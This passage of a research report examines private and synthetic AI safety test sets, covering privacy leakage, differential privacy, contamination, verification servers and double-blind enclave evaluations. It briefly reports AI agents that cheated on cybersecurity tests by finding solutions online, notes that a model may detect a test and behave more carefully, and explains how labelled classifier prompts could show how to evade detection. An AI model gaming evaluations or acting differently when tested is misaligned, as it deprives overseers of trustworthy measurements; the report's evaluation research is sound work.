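Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. In January 2026 the forum listed classifiers among the possible safeguards and said that secrecy makes it hard for companies to design effective tests. It proposed developing nuclear safety tests that use no sensitive or classified information. No accuracy figures for Anthropic's classifier appear to have been made public since those of August 2025. Secrecy may be one reason, because the forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* releases material only after experts have reviewed it for hazards.

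Anthropic still relied on partners to assess nuclear risks, according to its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In the card, Anthropic also said that restricted access to information limited its understanding of who might misuse its models to make weapons of mass destruction, and how.

On 27 February the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, which put the partnership with NNSA in doubt (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy, NNSA's parent department, was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). If the joint work ended, Anthropic would lose the experts who could check new test prompts against classified knowledge.

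Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven kinds of misuse, including biological misuse and conventional weapons development, but not nuclear weapons. The company chose only the most notable and novel cases, so the omission doesn't show that nobody sought help with nuclear weapons. The report would also omit such attempts if the classifier had missed them.

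## What can a public synthetic test set leak?

A public synthetic test set can reveal facts about the people in the private data, hazardous or classified knowledge, or the content of the private test. Disclosure risk, the chance that a published data set reveals something confidential, covers all of these leaks. But the usual measures of disclosure risk come from official statistics and medicine, and they detect only leaks about people.

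A synthetic test set that protects privacy can still be dangerous to publish. In *Privasis*, Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) had language models write 1.4 million medical, legal, financial and other personal records with no real records to imitate. They used a model with web search to check more than 1,000 of the invented people, and it classified none of them as real. Questions about nerve agents written in the same way would not expose real people either, but they could still be hazardous.

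Conversely, a weapons expert who checks a test set for hazardous knowledge has no reason to notice that one prompt retells a particular user's conversation. Neither a privacy check nor an expert's review would show that a harmless question about ibuprofen paraphrases a question the company still uses to test new models.

### Facts about people

Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, asked 13 privacy experts how to measure what synthetic tables reveal about people. They distinguish several kinds of disclosure:

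- *Identity disclosure* means that someone correctly attaches a name to a record.
- *Attribute disclosure* means that someone infers a sensitive fact about a person, such as a diagnosis.
- *Membership disclosure* means that someone learns that a person's record was in the source data.

The experts agreed that a correct guess about someone counts as attribute disclosure only if that person's presence in the private data makes the guess more accurate. Suppose a synthetic set shows that most people who ask about a certain drug have kidney disease. A reader can then guess that a neighbour who takes the drug has the disease too, even if the neighbour never used the chatbot. If an attacker guesses the diagnosis correctly for 68% of similar people outside the data and 70% of people in it, the set has revealed very little about individuals. It has revealed a lot if the figure for people in the data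 is 95%.

The harm from membership disclosure depends on what the people in the data have in common. Revealing that someone's conversations are in the data may do little harm if everyone in it once asked a chatbot about medicines, but it does more harm if they are all patients of an addiction clinic.

Pilgram and colleagues show that the usual tests can measure the wrong version of this risk. They simulated a data set of 1,000 of the 2,172 young people with HIV in Ottawa. Most tests assume that the attacker already has a list of people with HIV and wants to know who is in the data. A random guess from that list is right 46% of the time. An attacker who wants to learn who has HIV has to start from all 322,835 young people in the city, and a random guess is right only 0.3% of the time. An attack on the synthetic data was also far less precise in that case.

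### Why low similarity is weak evidence of safety

Many companies that sell synthetic data software test privacy by measuring how close each synthetic record is to the nearest record in the generator's training data. They take the same measurement for real records the generator never saw. The synthetic data pass if they are no closer to the training data than those unseen records are.

Ganev and De Cristofaro examined twelve such companies in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (2023). Five offered no differential privacy and relied on similarity tests or filters. One weakness of these tests is that they use summary statistics, often the 5th percentile of the distances. In a synthetic set of 2,000 conversations, the 5th percentile is roughly the 100th-smallest distance, so dozens of conversations, including all 20 about overdoses, could be near-copies of real ones without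 affecting the result.

A filter that deletes every synthetic record close to a real one can reveal where the real records are. If the remaining synthetic records are dense enough, the deletions leave visible holes around the real ones. Ganev and De Cristofaro plotted an example and compared it to Swiss cheese.

They also built an attack that recovered 78% to 100% of the most unusual real records, using synthetic data that had passed the tests. The attacker could generate as many synthetic data sets as needed and see the test scores for each one. These percentages don't apply to a company that publishes a single test set, because outsiders have much less to work with. But passing the same tests still wouldn't prove that the published set leaks nothing.

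Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, studied an attacker who sees only one published data set. In their set-up, a coin toss decides whether a chosen person's record goes into the source data, and the attacker has to guess the result. The attacker's advantage is

$$\text{Adv} = \Pr[\text{guess "in"} \mid \text{in}] - \Pr[\text{guess "in"} \mid \text{out}].$$

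An attacker's advantage in inferring whether someone's record is in the original data is 1 if the attacker has that data and 0 if they are only guessing. Stadler and colleagues found that synthetic tables made without differential privacy didn't protect people with unusual records, whose presence in the original data an attacker could infer with high confidence. They conclude that studies that judge privacy by the similarity between synthetic and original records severely underestimate the risk.

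High similarity doesn't prove a leak either. Thousands of people ask how much ibuprofen they can take, so a synthetic question with the same wording doesn't expose any of them. This is another reason Pilgram's experts advised against using similarity alone to report privacy.

### Finding source records from synthetic text

Membership inference means guessing whether a record was in the source data. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested it on text in *The Canary's Echo*. They prepared 1,000 extra texts and gave each a 50% chance of being added to a training set of film reviews or news articles. They then trained a language model on that set and had it write a synthetic set of the same size. The attacker saw only the synthetic set and had to work out which of the extra texts the researchers had added.

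The best attack counted how often pairs of neighbouring words occurred in the synthetic set. If the pairs in a text were more common than expected, the text had probably been in the training data. Meeus and colleagues measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the attack gives a higher score to a text that was in the data than to one that wasn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The attack's highest AUCs for texts resembling the rest of the data were 0.74 on film reviews and 0.68 on news.

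Attacks that looked for synthetic texts similar to the target did worse, with an AUC of at most 0.60. The evidence was in small changes in word frequencies across the whole set, so someone who read the synthetic texts one by one, or compared each with its nearest original, would probably have missed it.

This test deliberately favored the attacker. Each added text appeared 12 to 16 times in the training data, and the attacker could train comparison models on nearly the same data. Even so, an attacker who wrongly flagged 1% of the texts absent from the training data found only 4% to 10% of those present. A conversation that occurs once should be harder to detect, but a user who asks the chatbot about the same rare illness every week is closer to the tested case.

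Stadler and colleagues found that unusual records in tables were the most exposed, but in the text experiment very strange texts left almost no trace in the synthetic set. Although the model had memorised these texts, it rarely wrote anything similar when asked for an ordinary review. The most exposed texts began like a normal review and continued with less predictable words. A real conversation can easily have this form, with a common question followed by unusual personal details.

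Rewording each private conversation is unlikely to be enough to prevent leaks. Ma and Rajtmajer (2026) argue in *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* that simple rephrasing doesn't resist membership inference because the meaning stays largely the same.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect what the owner publishes. Let $G$ be a method that generates synthetic data, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two source data sets that differ by one record. The method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

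$$\Pr[G(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[G(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. If we ignore it, no output can be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with a person's record as without it. Seeing the output can therefore raise an attacker's odds that the record was in the data by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The table shows how much this could raise the attacker's belief.

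| $\varepsilon$ | Largest ratio, $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 7% |
| 4 | 55 | 98% | 36% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks usually achieve less. But at an $\varepsilon$ of 4, which many researchers consider strong protection, the guarantee alone still allows an attacker to be nearly certain. Pilgram's experts agreed that $\varepsilon$ is a poor measure of disclosure risk unless it is close to zero, and that data owners should still test differentially private synthetic data as they would any other synthetic data.

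The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If each conversation is a record and a user has had ten, the formula applies ten times and the ratio for that user is $e^{10\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, that is about 22,000, which gives no real protection. A company with repeat users has to treat all of a person's conversations as one record.

Some methods apply the guarantee to only one step. Ma and Rajtmajer generate several abstracted versions of each private text, add noise to their similarity scores and keep the version with the highest score. The guarantee covers the choice between versions but not their content, which is derived from the private text. They also filter out personal details and memorised passages, and report an attack AUC close to 0.5, or chance level. This experimental result is encouraging, but it doesn't provide a mathematical guarantee for the published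 text.

### How much quality does the guarantee cost?

One common way to generate synthetic text privately is to train a language model on the private texts while limiting how much each example can change the model and adding random noise to every update. Another is to generate candidate texts with a model that hasn't been trained on the private texts. The private texts are then used only to choose among the candidates, by counting how many private texts are closest to each one and adding noise to the counts.

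*Evaluating Differentially Private Generation of Domain-Specific Text* (Sun, Zahid and colleagues, 2025) compared a method of each kind on five specialist data sets by training classifiers on the synthetic texts and testing them on real ones. With $\varepsilon$ at 4 or below, these classifiers scored on average about half as high as classifiers trained on real texts.

*SYNBENCH* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, extended this work to four methods and nine data sets. It measured how much of the gap between a trivial guess and training on real data each method closed. Under differential privacy, each method's best result closed between 53% and 76% of the gap, and the worst results were below the trivial guess.

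One of the data sets contains social media posts about the side effects of medicines. The table gives the scores of one classifier trained on text from the voting method.

| Training data | Score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Real posts | 78.6 |
| Synthetic posts, no privacy limit | 63.1 |
| Synthetic posts, $\varepsilon = 4$ | 56.8 |
| Synthetic posts, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 42.2 |
| None (always guess the most common label) | 41.8 |

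About two-thirds of the loss at $\varepsilon = 4$ also occurred without any privacy limit. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the synthetic posts were almost useless for this task.

None of these experiments measured a chatbot's failure rate, which synthetic data might preserve better or worse than a classifier's accuracy. Rare failures are the main concern, because the noise has to hide the effect of any single conversation and so also tends to hide patterns that occur in only a few.

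Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*, point out that differential privacy doesn't stop a synthetic text from closely resembling a rare private one. Their method groups private texts by meaning and generates new ones only from groups that contain many users. On four benchmarks, it was about as useful as the best existing private method and protected unusual texts better. But a safety test made this way could leave out the overdose conversations, because the method excludes groups with few users.

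The differential privacy guarantee also doesn't cover anything the generator learned earlier. If a company trains its language model on user conversations, then applies differential privacy only when it adapts the model to write test items, the guarantee doesn't protect those conversations. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues found that data sets that overlapped more with public training data tended to give better synthetic text and more successful attacks. Their attack still found some evidence of membership at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. In some settings it did better than the theory allows, which could be due to chance or to the generator having seen the data earlier.

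### Accurate answers to enough questions reveal the data

No generator can completely remove the conflict between fidelity and secrecy. Suppose each of $n$ people has a secret yes-or-no answer, such as whether they have kidney disease, and an outsider can ask how many answers in any group are yes. If the counts are exact, the outsider can learn one person's answer by asking about a group that includes that person, then about the same group without them.

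Small errors in the counts prevent this simple subtraction, but they don't prevent an attack that combines many answers. Ganev and De Cristofaro quote a summary of the principle: "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy in a spectacular way." The summary describes a result that Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003. If every error is much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of people, an outsider can combine the answers to a manageable number of random questions and recover nearly everyone's secret. For 2,000 people, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 45, or 2.2% of the total.

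Users can count anything in a synthetic data set, so they can ask as many questions as they like. If all the answers were close to those from the private data, they would reveal that data. General utility therefore always has a limit, though the owner can choose where to set it.

A safety test may need only a few accurate statistics, and publishing these leaks much less about the private data. Suppose a company publishes one model's failure rate on its 2,000 private conversations. A single conversation can change that rate by at most 0.05 percentage points, so noise averaging 0.05 points is enough to achieve $\varepsilon = 1$. If the company publishes 40 such rates and wants the same total protection, simple accounting gives each rate $\varepsilon = 1/40$. The noise in each rate then averages 2 points, which is too much for a 5% safety limit. A public test set that gives accurate rates for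 every model and topic may therefore be incompatible with strong privacy, even though a single accurate rate is compatible with it.

### Hazardous knowledge in harmless-looking questions

The questions in a hazardous test set can leak information even if the owner withholds the answers. Suppose an expert writes 300 questions about a dangerous process, all answerable from a textbook. If 60 of them are about one ordinary-looking step, a reader learns that the expert considers this step important, perhaps because most attempts fail there. US classification rules have long accounted for this problem by allowing a compilation of unclassified facts to be classified if it reveals a connection between them.

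Prompts with labels reveal more than prompts alone. If Anthropic published the labelled prompts it used to test its nuclear classifier, a reader could look for two that differ in only one detail but have different labels. That detail is probably a warning sign, and someone who wanted to avoid detection would then know to leave it out.

Deleting the most dangerous questions from a test set may not prevent a leak, because the gap can also reveal information. If a set covers nine of the ten steps in a well-known process, readers will wonder why the tenth is missing.

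Differential privacy doesn't help here, because it protects single records. Suppose 500 of 2,000 classified records depend on the same secret fact. Removing any one of them leaves 499, so the output hardly changes, and a generator can reproduce the fact without breaking the guarantee. This is intended, because the method aims to hide individuals while preserving what many records have in common. Pilgram and colleagues likewise don't count the discovery of general patterns as a privacy violation, but in a classified data set the general pattern can be the secret.

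In principle, an owner could protect the fact by treating all 500 records as one and dividing $\varepsilon$ by 500, as for a user with ten conversations. A ratio of 2.7 for the whole group would require an $\varepsilon$ of 0.002 for each record, and the added noise would destroy nearly everything else in the data.

The only direct check for leaks is to have someone who knows the secret read the test set. The reviewer has to examine the whole set, including its labels and how often each topic occurs, because each question may look harmless by itself. Even this review can't guarantee that the set leaks nothing, since an attacker may combine the questions with information the reviewer didn't consider.

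### How paraphrased items contaminate a private test

Paraphrased test items can contaminate a private set without repeating any of its sentences. Suppose a private question asks whether someone with kidney disease can take ibuprofen for back pain, and the public synthetic version asks whether a father with weak kidneys can take it for a headache. Training a model on the public question also teaches it to answer the private one. The model may still fail when a user asks about a different painkiller, but it will look safer on the private test.

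In *CapBencher*, Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane (2026) trained models on English test questions and then tested them on translations into Spanish, French, German, Japanese and Thai. Accuracy also rose in several of these languages, although the models hadn't trained on the translations. The experiment didn't cover paraphrases within one language, but models would probably connect those to the original questions more easily, because translation is a more extreme kind of rewording.

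A public set can also leak answers during a test. Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, searched the center's records for AI agents that had cheated. They reported in 2025 that some agents had used the internet to find solutions to cybersecurity exercises, in at least 0.3% of the records on one benchmark. An agent with internet access could similarly be given a private question and find its synthetic counterpart online, with the answer.

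CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends limiting internet access where the task allows it. It also suggests that test developers share solutions only on request, and says evaluators can publish data on a representative subset of tasks while keeping the rest hidden. This reduces the damage, but a more representative public subset also lets a model developer learn more about the hidden tasks.

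The same conflict applies to retro-holdouts such as the copy of TruthfulQA. Imitating individual questions was harmless there because the originals were already public. If the originals had been a private test, every close imitation would have weakened that test.

An owner can limit the damage by generating synthetic items from only half of the private set. Suppose the company uses 1,000 of its conversations as sources and sets the other 1,000 aside. If a new model fails 2% of the source conversations and 5% of the unused ones, the difference is too large to plausibly be chance, and the published set has probably contaminated its sources. The owner can then rely on the unused half. But training on the synthetic set may also improve answers to the unused half if both cover the same topics, so a small difference doesn't prove that nothing leaked. Secure computing can run a private test without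 exposing its items, so the owner doesn't have to publish imitations.

### Public and held-out scores for DeepSeek V4

A model that does much better on public tests than on private ones may have trained on the public ones, but there are usually other possible explanations. CAISI (2026) found such a gap in DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. In DeepSeek's own results, the model roughly matched leading US models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it was about as capable as GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

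CAISI describes two of its tests as held out and uncontaminated. One is PortBench, its own unpublished test of rewriting command-line programs in another programming language. The table compares PortBench with SWE-bench Verified, the public coding test that OpenAI abandoned partly because of leakage.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held out) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 3 points |
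| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 19 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 30 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 points |

DeepSeek's model was 5 points behind Opus on the public test and 16 points behind on the held-out one. On the other held-out test, a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, DeepSeek's model scored 46%, Opus 63%, and GPT-5.5 79%.

CAISI doesn't claim that contamination caused the gap, and its figures don't show this. The score of GPT-5.4 mini, a US model, fell slightly more than DeepSeek's. The two coding tests also measure different skills, and CAISI let models use twice as many tokens on PortBench. PortBench may simply be better at separating strong models from weaker ones.

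DeepSeek also chose which benchmarks to report, and a developer naturally prefers those on which its model does well, whereas CAISI had committed to its tests in advance. DeepSeek's model also scored well below Opus on cybersecurity exercises (32% against 46%), although these came from an outside platform and models may have seen some of them. If exposure to public tests were the main explanation, DeepSeek's model should have done better on these exercises. A real weakness in long technical tasks would explain both results.

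All four models rank in the same order on both coding tests, so the public test alone would have identified the same best model. However, it would have given a different estimate of how far behind DeepSeek was.

### A built-in alarm for leaked answers

Ishida and colleagues designed CapBencher to detect contamination from a model's score alone. They change each question so that it has several equally acceptable answers, pick one at random and publish only that one as correct. For example, they might tell the model to solve an arithmetic problem and then add either 1 or −1 to the result. A model that solves every problem still has to guess which answer was published, so it should get about 50%. With $L$ equally likely answers, the highest expected accuracy is $1/L$.

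A score significantly above this cap suggests that the model has learned the published answers. On 1,000 questions with a 50% cap, a model that hasn't learned them has less than a 5% chance of getting 527 or more right. When the researchers deliberately trained Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models on capped questions, their scores rose above the cap, and larger models generally exceeded it sooner.

The method can also detect leaks from a test that stays private. In one experiment, researchers used an automated search to combine three models that each scored about 40% on a set of maths problems capped at 50%. The search used only the overall score of each combination, not the answers, and eventually found a combination that scored 56.5%, above the cap. A developer who can submit many versions of a model to a private test can therefore learn some of its answers from the scores alone.

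CapBencher can miss partial contamination. Suppose a model can solve 80% of the problems honestly, so its expected score is 40%. If it has also memorised the published answers to a share $c$ of the questions, its expected score is

$$c + (1-c) \times 0.4.$$

This reaches 52.7% only when $c$ is about 21%. A model that had memorised a tenth of the answers would score 46%, too low to trigger the alarm. Ishida and colleagues suggest an additional check for such cases, but only someone with access to the true answers can run it.

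The random answers also make scores less precise. For the maths benchmark GSM8K, the standard deviation of the estimated accuracy rises from 0.011 to 0.027. An evaluator would need about six times as many questions to regain that precision. That may be acceptable for a maths test whose questions are quick to write, but not for a safety test whose questions take an expert days to write.

The method suits questions with a fixed answer, such as the highest safe dose of a medicine. It doesn't work as well for testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests. A developer can train a model to refuse all the published requests without the model memorising any random answers, so the cap can't detect this training.

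It also shouldn't be used to hide hazardous answers. In the multiple-choice version, the published answer is one of the two options next to the true one, so a reader can narrow the true answer from four options to two.

To check whether a synthetic set has contaminated its private source, the owner also needs to make the same random choice for each private question and its synthetic counterpart, such as adding 1 to both answers. Otherwise, a model that has memorised the public answers will match the private ones only half the time. Its score on the private test will stay below the cap, even if training on the public set has greatly improved its ability to solve the private questions.

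## Can outsiders use private test data without seeing it?

Outsiders can get results from private test data without reading it. The owner can run their analysis for them, tell them only whether a synthetic result is close to the private one, or publish part of the test and hide the rest. An evaluator and an AI developer can also load a secret test and a secret model into a sealed computing environment, where neither side sees what the other brought. The final result comes from real private data, so it doesn't depend on how accurate a synthetic copy is. However, these methods take longer, give up some privacy and still require outsiders to rely on whoever keeps the data.

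### Validation servers

A validation server is a service in which the data holder runs an outsider's analysis on the confidential data and returns the checked result. The Census Bureau offers one, free of charge, to users of the SIPP Synthetic Beta, whose regression results often differ from the confidential ones. As of July 2025, the procedure had five steps:

1. The researcher applies with a short project description and a list of variables. The bureau usually approves applications within five business days and sends a download link for the synthetic files.
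2. The researcher writes the analysis in one of two statistics programs and runs it on the synthetic files until it produces no errors.
3. The researcher fills in a memo that lists every requested result, then uploads the code and the synthetic output.
4. Staff run the same code on the confidential file.
5. Staff check the output for disclosure risk and email the approved results.

The last check matters most for small groups. Suppose the company with 2,000 private conversations about medicines ran such a service, and an outsider asked for failure rates by language, age and illness. A rate for 1,000 Spanish conversations reveals almost nothing about any one user. But if only three users are over 80 and have a rare disease, a table showing that all three asked about overdoses reveals that each of them did. The Census Bureau therefore requires rounded results, delays requests with small samples,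 and limits the amount of output per project.

The bureau accepts uploads only at the beginning and in the middle of each month. A simple request with clean code then takes at least seven business days, and the bureau promises no maximum. Stanley and Totty, who used to help run the service, say that staff read the code, ran it and reviewed the output by hand, and that the code often broke because a file was missing or the software versions differed. They think that the bureau could automate much of this work, but that the service as designed would be hard to extend to many more users.

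An outsider who receives only a number also can't see errors in how it was produced. *Differentially private significance tests for regression coefficients* (2017) gives the example of a researcher who requests a regression that fits the confidential data poorly and never finds out. In a safety test, the grader might count polite refusals as dangerous answers, and the outsider would see only a high failure rate. The owner could reduce this problem by having a person check a sample of the grades and reporting how many were wrong.

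### Verification servers

A verification server reports only how close a result from synthetic data is to the confidential result. For a stand-in test set, it could report only whether the public and private failure rates agree within the equivalence margin, without revealing the private rate.

*Providing Access to Confidential Research Data Through Synthesis and Verification* (Barrientos, Bolton and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that combined a synthetic file for wide use, a verification server and secure access to the real data for approved researchers. The team believed it was the first full example of this approach on complex social science data. The data covered 3.5 million US federal employees from 1988 to 2011. The team looked for racial differences in pay in the synthetic file, used the verification server to check which ones held up, and then repeated the analysis on the real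 records. Under their model, the pay gap between white and Black women had grown over time, and Asian men had earned substantially less than white men for much of the period. The team knew of no earlier public study that had documented either finding in such detail.

This was a demonstration, not a working service. The same team made the synthetic file, asked the questions and had access to the real records. The government had not decided whether to release the synthetic file more widely.

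Each answer from a verification server also leaks a little information. Suppose the company's server gives exact answers to questions such as "Is the private failure rate above 5%?" The number of failures among 2,000 conversations has only 2,001 possible values, so an outsider could find it with 11 questions by halving the range each time. The server would then have revealed as much as a validation server does.

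Barrientos and colleagues therefore designed their verification measures to satisfy differential privacy, which limits how much the answers can reveal about any one person. A common technique is to divide the records into groups and repeat the analysis in each. With 50 groups, each would contain about 70,000 federal employees. The server counts the groups in which the pay gap exceeds some threshold, adds random noise to the count and reports the result. Each employee's records are all in one group, so they can change the count by at most 1, and noise with an average size of 1 is enough for $\varepsilon = 1$. A reported count near 50 strongly suggests that the pay gap does exceed the threshold.

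The technique needs a lot of data. If the company split its 2,000 conversations into 50 groups of 40, a chatbot with a 5% failure rate would fail about twice per group, and about 13% of the groups would contain no failures at all. The company would do better to add noise to the overall failure rate and compare the result with the margin. But each answer could still reveal a little more about the conversations, so the company would eventually have to close the server or accept weaker privacy protection.

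*Differentially Private Verification of Survey-Weighted Estimates* (2024) deals with surveys in which some respondents count for more than others. A safety test needs similar weighting if its owner includes every overdose conversation but only one in 20 ordinary ones. Each ordinary conversation must then count 20 times in the failure rate, so hiding its effect takes more noise.

Verification doesn't save much work either. Stanley and Totty point out that researchers still have to meet the coding standards and wait in a queue, and that the agency still has to use staff time and give up some privacy for each request.

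### A public half and a hidden half

Owners can avoid most of these requests by publishing part of the test. MLCommons, a non-profit industry body that runs AI benchmarks, does this with AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots. The test covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and hate. MLCommons says the test has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 hidden official prompts in each language. Suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as one test needed, and MLCommons split the pool in two.

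The two halves of a random split differ only by chance. Let $p$ be a model's failure rate on the whole pool and $n$ the number of prompts in each half. Over all possible random splits, the standard deviation of the difference between the two failure rates is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With a failure rate of 5% and 12,000 prompts in each half, the standard deviation of the difference between halves is 0.28 percentage points, so 95% of random splits would give a difference below about 0.55 points. The formula applies to any model that hasn't trained on either half, including future models, because the assignment of prompts doesn't depend on any model. It doesn't apply to a separately written set. GPT-4 Turbo's version of the reading test DROP was much easier than the original, and writing more questions of the same kind would not have reduced that gap.

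MLCommons says it balanced the two sets so that a system should score similarly on both. Balancing by hazard can bring the scores closer than a random split would. But if MLCommons used existing models' scores to balance the sets, the match would be less certain for new models.

A close match still isn't enough for every decision. Each half has only about 1,000 prompts per hazard, so the 95% limit for a single hazard rises to about 1.9 points. AILuminate's top grade requires fewer than 0.1% unsafe responses, or at most 11 in 12,000. A chatbot with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would get different grades on the two halves about half the time.

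The hidden half also makes it possible to detect training on the public half, because a model trained on the practice prompts should do better on them than on the official ones. MLCommons asks developers not to train on the practice prompts, but it offers the practice test for repeated use while they improve a model's safety. A developer who keeps the changes that improve the practice score can fit the model to those prompts without training on them.

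Hidden prompts also become less useful over time. MLCommons (2026) reports that 26 benchmarks rated under the BenchRisk framework had a median score of 5 out of 100 for how long they stay useful. AILuminate scored 75, but MLCommons expects it to degrade too and plans to replace prompts that no longer distinguish between models. If it replaces only hidden prompts, the two sets will no longer be halves of one pool. It would have to split each new batch at random between them to keep the comparison valid.

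Publishing a random half of a test set and keeping the rest private works when the only reason for secrecy is contamination. MLCommons could publish half of its prompts because paid writers had made them up. But a hospital can't publish a random half of its patients' conversations, and a weapons laboratory can't publish half of its answer key.

### The double-blind pilot

A statistical agency can read a researcher's code before running it, and the researcher has little reason to object. But AI developers guard their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. If an evaluator uses the developer's online service instead, the developer's servers receive every prompt. AILuminate's official test has this weakness. MLCommons has agreements with AI providers to keep their abuse filters from blocking the test's thousands of harmful requests, and these agreements may also make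 it easier for a provider to identify the test.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners announced a way to keep both the model and the prompts secret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. Google supplied the weights, the code that runs the model and the cloud computer. MLCommons supplied reserve AILuminate prompts that no model had processed. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, encrypted those prompts, decrypted the responses and graded them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context. OpenMined, a privacy-software non-profit, provided the program that coordinated the work. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states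 that the evaluators never saw the weights and Google never saw the prompts or responses.

The model ran in a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the cloud provider can't read it. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it has loaded, a process called attestation. Each side sends its data only if the fingerprint matches the one it expects.

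That protects one customer from a dishonest cloud provider, but two customers who share an enclave also need protection from each other. Google's code could in principle copy AVERI's prompts and send them out. Both sides could rule this out by reading all the code, but each side's code may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each side black out parts of its code. A program then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The code runs only after both sides approve it, and they agree beforehand who receives the result.

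The pilot fell short of this design in three ways:

- Some of Google's code depended on its own private software, and rewriting it would have taken too long. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all of it or check it against the approved list, and accepted this.
- Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they can't rebuild it to confirm that it produces the same fingerprint.
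- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

The method assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't work together against a user, but in AVERI's pilot the cloud provider was part of Google, whose model AVERI was testing. Enclaves can also have ordinary security flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues, eight of them serious, in another company's service. The pilot still offers much better protection than sending prompts to Google in plain text, but AVERI had to trust Google for part of that protection.

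Encryption uses less than 5% of computing power, according to Trask and colleagues, who cite the chip maker NVIDIA. Legal agreements and code review took far more effort. The model fitted on a single graphics processor, but the largest models need many, so the team's next step is to link several secure machines.

As recently as 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tested a similar enclave without putting any real secrets at risk. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only the code both sides approved.

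### What the pilot could not show

The public still doesn't know how safe Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a score. In Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026), Isaac, Messing and Lum expect the method to be especially important for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. Those testers would also have reasons to keep results secret.

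Even a published score would have depended on the prompts, and attestation can show which software processed them but not whether they measure the right thing. AILuminate's prompts are single invented messages, so a chatbot that complies only after ten requests could pass. A model inside an enclave still receives the prompts, so it may also detect that they are a test and behave more carefully.

Testing secret weights in private also doesn't show that users get the same model. Google could show that they do by publishing a fingerprint of the tested weights and letting an auditor compare it with the public version. The auditor would also need to check the surrounding software, which caused most of the largest errors when OpenAI simulated the deployment of its models.

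The same technology could let outsiders check figures such as OpenAI's, which so far only OpenAI can calculate. An auditor could load a secret grader into an enclave, the company could load its users' private messages, and the enclave would output only a failure rate. But nobody outside the company would read the messages, so a biased sample or a poor grader would be hard to notice.

### Does a public design make a hidden test trustworthy?

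Truong and colleagues recommend private content with a public design, partly on the basis of economic models of people who try to game a known rule. Developers who know only the general aim of a test have to improve more broadly, because they don't know exactly what earns a good score and so can't work on that alone.

The main example is the SAT. The College Board, which runs it, publishes detailed specifications for the exam and studies of how well scores predict college grades, so a sceptic can judge the exam without seeing next month's questions.

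Most AI safety tests have no equivalent of those grades. The closest would be how often each model fails with real users, which usually only the developer can measure. Outsiders can learn from a published design why a test should predict failures, but they also need evidence that it does.

Outsiders also have to trust the keeper to follow the design. Truong and colleagues worry about keepers who sell services to the companies they rank. MLCommons is a non-profit, but employees of AI companies help to develop its AILuminate benchmark, and sponsors could have their systems included in the first published results. The benchmark's grading model is private, and developers who take the official test receive only a grade report, with no list of failed prompts. MLCommons replies that it defines the test through an open process, that several outside suppliers write the prompts, and that nobody gains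 from cheating in the long run. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that the test favours one company, but it is less convincing if all the companies would prefer an easier test.

Organizations that keep test data private can give outsiders more to check. MLCommons plans to record who wrote each prompt, when and why. It could also publish prompts after retiring them, which would let anyone judge their quality without spoiling the current test. An independent auditor could read a random sample of the prompts still in use. The auditor's funding matters too. Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, said AVERI took no payment for the Gemini test. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts credits for using their models, including from Google DeepMind.

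### Drafting on synthetic data, deciding on private data

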